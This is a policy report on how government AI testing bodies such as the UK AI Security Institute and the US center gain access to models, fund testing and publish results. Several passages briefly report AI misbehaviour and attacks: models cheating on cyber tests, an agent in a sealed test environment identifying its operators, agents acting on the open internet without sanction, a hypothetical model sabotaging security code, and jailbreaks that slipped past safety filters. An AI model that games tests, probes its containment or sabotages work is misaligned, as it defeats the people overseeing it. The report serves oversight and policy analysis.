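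### Models used only inside a company

Developers use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them. A test tied to release can come too late for the risks of this internal use, or never happen.

Before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic gave it a new 24-hour review of whether it would act as intended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks across a network, the kind it worried about most, were hard to test in a short time.

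Suppose a company finishes a model in March, uses it to write code and run experiments, and releases it in September. A pre-release government test in August would come five months after the model gained access to the company's systems. If the model had planted a flaw in the company's security software in April, the test would come too late to prevent that. If the company never released the model, there would be no test. Staff may also use a version with fewer safeguards and more permissions than customers get, so testing the public version may reveal little about the risks inside the company.

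The UK's AI Security Institute simulated the use of models for safety research inside an AI company and measured their tendency to sabotage the work. Anthropic supplied pre-release snapshots of two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The realism of such a simulation depends on what the testers know about the tools, permissions and supervision that the company really gives its models, and only the developer can tell them that.

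### Who may publish

The UK institute published its results for Mythos Preview and its report on the July incident, so its agreements clearly allow some publication, though how much is unclear. Hurel and colleagues suggest contract terms that include protection for intellectual property, the destruction of data after a test, and a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous capabilities, but none of these would require anyone to tell the public.

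British ministers usually won't name the models that the institute receives. In January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models. He replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters. In February, he cited "commercial and security reasons" for not saying whether the institute had assessed xAI's Grok before launch (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026), and an answer in March was much the same.

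Rost points out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model. A developer that refuses in private therefore loses no public goodwill.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The best-documented refusal became public through the press. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners on 1 September 2026, and the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it before launch but the UK institute had not. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like an earlier case, though the institute received that model soon after release.

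Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision at the time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who avoided criticising the company and said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release only the week before.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations and that the company was working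 with the government to extend access to international partners "as quickly as possible".

The request reportedly also covered models that the two companies launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company replied to Kelly's questions.

A request to wait can have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose a developer has a model ready 35 days before launch and asks the UK institute to wait until the American review is finished. If the review takes 30 days, the institute has five days left to test the model before launch, and if the review takes 35, the institute has none. The institute could still test the public version after launch, but it would need the developer's help to get a copy with reduced safeguards.

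On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may now share models with the institute early without defying the White House.

Observers disagreed about what the Mythos 5.1 decision meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called it "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW suggested that a single withheld model might be an exception. The September request seemed to support McBride's reading, but the October reversal weakened it. The UK institute's access changed twice in about six weeks for reasons that had little to do with what it offered or threatened.

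### Which developers have given the UK institute access

Narayan disclosed more in evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026 than in the written answers. According to eWeek, the minister said the institute was getting pre-deployment access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This wording allows exceptions, since a developer might not count a specialised or smaller model as "core".

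| Developer | Public evidence of early access for the UK institute in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The minister named it in July, and the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release |
| Anthropic | The minister named it in July, and the institute tested early copies of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but the company withheld Mythos 5.1 |
| Google DeepMind | The minister named it in July |
| Microsoft | It agreed to testing, but no model is publicly known to have reached the institute early |
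| xAI | Ministers would not say |
| Meta | Ministers would not say |
| Chinese developers | None known |

Microsoft's agreement dates from May 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* says that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to share models with both the American and British bodies. This may be wrong about xAI, because the official American announcement mentions only the US center. The minister also did not name xAI in July, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the institute was not receiving xAI's models early.

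PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* lists Meta among the companies that met American officials about the voluntary hacking tests. Meta also uses private testers, and on 6 August it disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test by the security firm Irregular. Private tests can find serious problems, but the developer chooses the tester and the terms, and governments may learn only what the developer discloses.

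No Chinese developer appears to have given either the British or the American body a model before release. Evaluators can partly make up for this when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. They can choose their own terms, test for as long as they like and train the model to stop refusing requests, though they still can't see the training data. But they get the weights at the same time as everyone else, including anyone who wants to misuse them.

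## What a small budget can and cannot test

An evaluator with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 can keep testing for as long as its money lasts, but the US center has little. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for it, according to the text reproduced by Federal Budget IQ, so the center could lawfully have received less. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations ask Congress for more money, puts the whole budget of the center's parent agency, NIST, at $1.85bn and NIST's AI work at $55m. The center received at most about 0.5% of NIST's budget.

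The UK institute (AISI) has £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff. ABC News puts the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British one.

Figures for other governments are harder to compare. The European Commission has said its AI Office employs more than 125 people, but they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office enforces a law as well as studying models. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9m of outside technical help evaluating models. Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50m over five years, or C$10m a year. Japan's institute is part of a larger government agency for information technology, whose budget also covers much other work.

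### Beside the developers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the company's median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the US center's entire $10m would cover AI use for about 17 researchers, with nothing left for salaries or offices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a top figure of $23,000 a day for the heaviest users, at which $10m would not cover two people for a year.

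These sums value AI use at customer prices, which probably exceed what the computation costs OpenAI. They are also rising quickly, though Emberson notes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the trend is recent and may not last. If it held for four more months, $10m would cover one median researcher's AI use.

Pay is just as unequal. Federal rules cap most US government salaries a little below $200,000, and in 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at up to roughly £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5m per employee. Some people accept the lower pay. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The US center has had more trouble keeping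 people, which may be due as much to its changes of leadership as to its salaries.

### How money becomes evidence

A small evaluator has to spend most of its money on people. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, twenty of them would use $6m of the US center's $10m. That would provide six or seven people each for hacking, biology and chemistry. They have to build new tests as well as run the old ones, because some tests become too easy with each generation of models.

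Evaluators also have to review what the models did. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get a high score without the skill the test was meant to measure. Software can flag suspicious runs, but a person still has to decide what happened.

Evaluators also need secure facilities. A tester who has switched off a model's safeguards has to run it in an environment it can't escape, which is hard to build. In April 2026, the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment on its own research platform. The agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute changed its security again after the July incident, in which agents took unsanctioned actions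 on the open internet, and in October it described work that remained. Classified tests also require approved rooms and staff with security clearances.

Studies with human participants cost the most per answer. To find out whether a model helps novices do something dangerous, researchers usually give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group succeed at a safe stand-in for the task. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Paying 400 people $50 an hour for 20 hours costs $400,000, before any laboratory or staff time. Participant pay alone would therefore use 4% of the US center's annual budget to answer one question about one model.

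Some human studies are easier to run. The UK institute's research on AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, drew on nearly 77,000 participants, who could take part through a short online conversation. Researchers can't test how much AI helps people with laboratory work that way.

### The July 2026 briefing on cheap tests

Computation used to be a minor part of an evaluation's budget, because extra time rarely helped a model that was stuck. The UK institute's research suggests this has changed, at least for hacking.

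Researchers in this work measure computation in tokens, fragments of text about three-quarters of a word long. An agent uses tokens as it reads, reasons and acts, and testers usually stop it at a fixed number. For AISI's July briefing, *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised that limit and measured how scores changed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the briefing, describes the design. The researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. They also added results for five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed, with a limit of 100 million. Each model made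 five attempts at each hacking task, including the simulated attack, and ten at each task in the other five sets, half of them with feedback on its answers.

On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

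The briefing also converts scores into a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that tested only at the lower limit would therefore underestimate both what models could do and how fast they were improving.

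The 14-hour figure is an estimate fitted to a set of fairly narrow tasks, and human time is a rough measure of difficulty. Agents in the hacking tests learned whether each attempted answer was right and could keep trying. This is fair for some attacks, where the attacker can tell when the attack has worked, but it would overstate a model's ability on work where mistakes stay hidden.

Extra tokens also don't help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points on a medical test, even with a token limit more than 600 times the usual one. In mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, but the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. For software tasks, the briefing reports a gain of about 25% from the same increase. But in the paper's comparison with the largest budgets that public testers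 already use, the software gains shrink to about 1 point or less. A tester who already spends heavily on software tasks may therefore be missing little.

### The price of an attempt

There is good evidence that evaluators need to spend more on hacking tests, and the first increase is cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security firm Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. Even the US center can afford that for every model it gets access to. Criminals can afford it too, which is a good reason to test at that level of spending.

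The bill grows because harder tasks need longer attempts. In the March study, each doubling of the token limit added about the same amount to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 percentage points, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million adds about 22 points, and gaining another 22 requires a limit of a billion. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model has already used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

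At $60 for 50 million tokens, one attempt at a task that uses a billion tokens would cost $1,200. Five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $600,000 for one model, or $6m a year for ten models. The US center would need another $6m for its 20 specialists, and the two together would exceed its budget. The UK institute could afford the $6m for testing, though it would have to give up something else. Prices per token are falling, but the tasks worth testing are getting longer.

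Five attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. Testers need about 100 attempts to measure a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. For a single task, that costs only $1,000 at $10 per attempt, but $120,000 at $1,200 per attempt.

Evaluators can save some of this money. The UK institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test only where the result is still uncertain. The institute's researchers are also trying to predict from short attempts how a model would do in long ones. If that works, small evaluators would gain the most. But a prediction would be weaker evidence than a completed attack, and a developer that disliked the result could reasonably point that out.

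An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose what to leave out. It can run many short tasks and miss what models do over days, or run a few long ones and learn little about biology or chemistry. It will probably skip minor updates and models that companies use only internally. A developer that knows these limits can guess which weaknesses a government test is unlikely to find.

### Who pays for the computation

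Neither the American nor the British government appears to have said publicly who pays when an evaluator runs a developer's model. Free access seems likely in at least some cases, because an unreleased model has no price. METR, a private nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that developers gave it free access and computing credits, though it did not accept payment for the work.

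For a standard set of hacking tasks, the gift would be worth a few thousand dollars, too little to make an evaluator beholden. But the 500 long attempts in the example above would use up to 500 billion tokens. Finishing them in 30 days would take up to about 17 billion tokens a day, on machines that the developer also needs for its customers and research. A developer could offer full cooperation and still set a daily limit that makes the long tests impossible.

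Paying the bill would only partly help the evaluator. It can't buy access to an unreleased model from anyone else, and the developer can still see the traffic on its own servers, including the test questions, unless the two sides agree otherwise. An agreement that fixed a daily token allowance and restricted what the developer may log would protect the evaluator better. The published terms of the American agreements include neither provision.

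### More public money and public computers

Congress could give the US center more money. In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100m, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. Under that limit, a center with a larger budget might buy more computation than its staff could use.

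An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, funding for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled, with a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December 2026. The center could therefore gain a legal foundation while its budget stays at about $10m.

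Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support, ABC News reports. A developer may have good reasons to want a competent federal tester, such as useful findings and one set of tests instead of many. But a budget of $100m a year would not by itself oblige OpenAI to share anything with the center.

Britain has also given its institute priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5bn. These mostly don't solve the token problem, because closed models run on machines the developer controls, and a British supercomputer can't run one unless the developer supplies the weights. The computers are valuable for running open-weight models, for training those models further to reveal hidden skills, and for the institute's own research on safeguards. They would matter more to the bargain if developers began sharing weights.

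The House committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This American program gives researchers and students access to computing power. It could help universities develop better tests, but it has the same limitation with closed models.

### Joint tests and borrowed capacity

Governments can divide the work. In a joint exercise in July 2025, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those for cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute explains that the participants cared more about method than results because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect outcomes. Countries need to do this tedious work on method before they can rely on each other's results.

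The British and American bodies jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The UK institute had also made an agreement with its Australian counterpart that May, and in June Britain and Germany had issued a joint statement on working together.

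Joint testing saves the most money on tools, methods and open-weight models, which partners can share freely. To test an unreleased closed model, each partner still needs the developer's consent, and the White House's request to delay British testing showed that one partner's government can interfere with another's testing. The savings also carry a risk, because if five countries rely on the same British hacking test and it has a flaw, all five will miss the same thing.

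A national government can also use its contractors' staff. The United States has federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using four of them, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by MITRE, to assess models under Executive Order 14409. These centers already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

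Using the laboratories looks like the fastest way to add capacity for classified tests, because the government would not have to build secure rooms from scratch or wait for new employees' clearances. However, the proposal acknowledges that adding another assessor takes time and resources, and the government gets a model for at most 30 days. Someone would also have to pay the laboratories.

Private evaluators offer skills that governments lack. In the March study, the UK institute and Irregular each ran their own private tasks and found the same pattern, which is stronger evidence than either could have produced alone. In October 2026, the US center gained a chemistry test, DualChem, through a partnership with the data company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test's purpose as helping agencies judge the risk of models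 in chemistry. Meta, a developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. That stake doesn't make DualChem a bad test, but an evaluator with $10m is poorly placed to refuse help from a company partly owned by a developer, or to check that help thoroughly.

### Fees charged to industry

Other American regulators get much of their money from the companies they regulate. The best-studied case is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Before the act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug, and companies lost sales while they waited. The companies agreed to pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted targets for review times. The target was 6 months for an urgent application and 12 months, later cut to 10, for an ordinary one.

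A company now pays the FDA more than $4m to submit a drug application with clinical data, whether or not the agency approves the drug. At first the agency could spend the fees only on reviews, not on monitoring drugs for harm after they went on sale. Congress loosened that restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. Industry fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates new targets with the industry.

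The evidence that an agency will go easy on companies that pay its staff is weaker than one might expect. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that reviews sped up because the FDA had more staff, and that it made little difference whether company fees or taxes paid for the staff. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found no significant rise in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons after the fees began.

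The deadlines may have done more harm than the payments. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. But the mechanism is believable, because a reviewer with only a week left has a reason to leave questions unresolved.

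By contrast, since 1990 Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. A power reactor's owner pays about $5m a year, plus roughly $300 for each hour that staff spend reviewing its applications and inspecting its plant. The fees pay for safety reviews, rule-making and the inspectors who work full-time at each plant. Congress decides how much the regulator may spend, and the fees are set to match, so an owner can't bargain over the budget by threatening not to pay.

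There seems to be no statistical study of the effect of nuclear fees comparable to the work on drug fees. In 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a safety inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. Staff paid by taxpayers would have seen that cost just as clearly, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of fees, but it does show that a regulator with compulsory funding can still be lenient.

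For AI, the amounts would be small. If five developers split the cost of a $100m testing body, each would pay $20m a year, about the cost of a year's AI use by 33 median OpenAI researchers at the October rate. Collecting the money would be difficult. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad result, which would give it a new way to pressure the evaluator. A compulsory fee would need a law, and a Congress willing to pass one could require access to the models in the same bill.

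The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers who opt in pay fees to support accredited private auditors, and that a federal clearinghouse decide which auditor examines which company. An auditor would then have less reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again, but a developer that expected an unfavourable audit could stay out.

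Developers would probably want something for their money, as drug companies wanted faster reviews for theirs. An AI evaluator that accepted a similar bargain might promise results within 30 days, which is long enough for automated hacking tests but too short for most studies with human participants. It would be safer to promise a preliminary result by the deadline and keep the right to continue testing afterward.

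## What evaluators offer developers, and the power to publish

Developers gain from government tests even when nobody pays a fee or promises a deadline. In the worked example, a developer would allow four days of testing even if it expected no law, because the test was worth $20m to it. The figure was illustrative, but Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of the benefits of such tests.

### Flaws found and fixed

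In September 2025, the two companies each published an account of their work with the British and American bodies. According to Anthropic, government testers attacked several versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. They found that a message could get past an early filter if it contained a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. The jailbreak encoded the conversation so that the filters didn't recognise it. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack.

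OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. According to OpenAI, the US center's staff at first thought the flaws were useless because the agent's other protections blocked them. The staff then got around those protections by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. Finding this attack took knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI.

The AI Security Institute says this kind of work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. The help is valuable, but it gives an evaluator only modest bargaining power, because a developer can instead pay private firms to attack its models and has more control over what those firms publish.

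The British body now seems to provide more of this help than the American one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at the reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies' reports list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US center. The UK institute has more than three times the staff and far more money, although Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15m rather than $10m because it counts half of a two-year federal loan. But these models came out around the time the White House reportedly told the center to stop publishing, so the center may have found flaws that the companies could not report.

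### Knowledge of weapons

Private testers can't easily replace a government's classified knowledge. From 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested Claude for nuclear risks. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that company staff could use it without seeing the secrets behind it.

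Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which it announced in August 2025. In a preliminary test on several hundred artificial prompts, the filter caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic then began using it on real conversations, where it flagged some harmless discussion of nuclear news.

A developer has no other lawful source for this kind of help, so it should give whoever provides it considerable bargaining power. The US center may not gain that power, though, because Anthropic dealt directly with the agency that held the knowledge. NIST lists the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies among the center's partners, but the center does not appear to have described a similar case of its own.

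### Credibility and influence over rules

When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety promises, the company replied that its model's testers included the UK institute. A test by a public body is useful in such a dispute because the company doesn't employ the tester.

A government evaluator's published findings can also help a company criticise a rival. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newest model, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Readers might discount these results because they come from a competitor, but the post also cites the US center's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That finding supports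 Anthropic's claim about the model's hacking ability, but not its comparison of the safeguards.

It is unclear how much customers care about government testing. A bank choosing between two models may be glad to know that a government has tested one of them, but nobody seems to have measured whether such tests increase sales.

Cooperation may also give a developer influence over later rules. The US center works with industry on voluntary standards and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. Anyone can comment, but a developer whose models the center has tested can say from experience which methods work. OpenAI called for a stronger center in early June 2026 and had earlier proposed a voluntary federal partnership in place of state laws. These proposals are consistent with a developer wanting a tester it knows to set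 the standard, but they don't prove that any developer has traded access for a particular rule.

### Whether tests have changed a release

Government tests have clearly changed safeguards, but there is much less evidence that they have changed release dates. No developer or government appears to have publicly attributed a delay to a result from the UK institute or the US center. The center found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had already released it.

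Anthropic did limit Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But Fasano and colleagues attribute that choice to the company's own expectation that other models would soon have similar skills and that attackers would use them.

The closest case came two months later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. According to a letter from five senators (U.S. Senate, 2026), the government cited an undisclosed security concern, later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding, and lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

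The US center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The senators did not say who had found the jailbreak. A technical finding may have led to a suspension, but it came after release, and no public evidence connects it to the center's tests.

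The record could understate the effect of testing, because a developer that gets a bad result three weeks before launch can delay the launch by a week without ever explaining why.

### How publication affects the bargain

An evaluator that can't fine a developer can still embarrass it by publishing results that contradict its claims. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. The US center gave GLM-5.2 a private software test, whose problems the model could not have seen in training, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) prints the company's claim alongside the center's correction.

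The center corrected Z.ai without losing access to the model, because it had downloaded the weights. If it published the same kind of correction about a closed model, the developer could provide its next model late or not at all. An evaluator worried about this can soften a result by leaving out the company's name, describing the problem in general terms, or letting the developer announce the finding in its own words. It can also delay publication until the developer fixes the problem, which is also good security practice. Outsiders who read a mild report can't tell whether the model did well or the evaluator softened the result.

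Publication can make a developer more or less willing to cooperate, depending on what the evaluator publishes. In the worked example with no law in prospect, the developer accepts at most four days of testing. If the evaluator names every developer that refuses access, and being named costs a developer $50m in lost business, the maximum rises to 14 days. If the evaluator instead publishes all its results but not refusals, and the developer sees a 20% chance of a bad result that would also cost $50m, the expected loss of $10m cuts the maximum from four days to two. If the evaluator publishes both refusals and results, the maximum is 12 days.

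These losses are invented, and a good result may be worth something to the developer, which would raise the lower figures. But the example suggests that an evaluator short of access should start by publishing refusals. British ministers instead decline to say which companies have given the UK institute their models.

### The halt to American reports

In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The center could continue testing and share its findings inside the government.

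Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the security reason, which was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, and the Journal called the order a win for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

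The first known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a senator in the president's own Republican Party. In a letter of 26 June (U.S. Senate, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

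The five senators who wrote on 3 August asked what standards and legal powers the administration used to restrict models, which agencies made the decisions, whether outside experts could help with the tests, and how a company could appeal. They did not ask about the halt to publication. Ten days later, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary for the "specific justifications" for blocking the center's reports, removing the documents about its agreements and forcing out two directors. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and he wanted answers by 1 September. In November, ABC News reported that the White House had not responded to specific questions about the center.

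### What the center still published

The center kept publishing some research, although ABC News also reported that it had stopped. A summary from CAISI (2026), as the center was then called, dates the release of the GLM-5.2 assessment to 17 July, five weeks after the reported halt. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. According to Khanna, it found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and has since issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

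All three assessments are of Chinese models. But the GLM-5.2 report also includes scores for American ones, some of which appear here as percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Solving difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
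| Answering olympiad science questions | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

For these capability tests, the center used versions of the American models that ordinary customers can't get, with the external filters removed. The models kept the refusals they had learned in training, so the hacking scores may still be too low. The center tested safeguards separately, using the public versions of the American models. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a software attack.

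The report gave American developers independent evidence that their models were more capable and better protected. Since June, the center has not published a report devoted to an American company's model and its particular weaknesses. The halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because NIST's list of the center's updates doesn't appear to include a report of that kind since the joint tests with Britain in late 2024. But it ruled out one about Mythos or GPT-5.6 any time soon.

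Reports on Chinese models have become narrower too. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards, but has no section on propaganda or censorship. The administration has not explained the omission, and fear of losing access can't be the reason, since anyone can download the model.

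### The British practice

The UK institute publishes more about American models than the US center does. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from more than 30 models over two years. The success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, though this was getting harder. A jailbreak for biological misuse took them 10 minutes to find in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

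Combined results like these show the public how fast the risks are changing, but they put little pressure on any one developer, because none of them looks worse than the others. The institute also publishes selected results under a model's name, as it did with Mythos Preview's simulated network attacks and the July 2026 incident. Its report on the incident embarrassed the institute as well as the companies, because the institute's own systems had let the agents act.

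Many of its other findings reach the public through the reports that developers publish with their models. This is practical because the developer can describe the flaw and the fix together. But it also lets the developer choose the wording, and readers don't learn what the developer left out.

### The case for secrecy

Evaluators should keep some of what they know secret. Criminals can use a working jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Test questions lose their value if they leak, because developers can train on them. Questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. Developers may also be franker with an evaluator that keeps their secrets. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides when to share the classified test results with developers and researchers, which is a sensible precaution for results that draw on intelligence.

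These reasons justify withholding methods more than withholding all results. The US center's report on GLM-5.2 gives the model's scores on biology questions without printing the questions. Testers can also wait for a fix before they publish, as the center and OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

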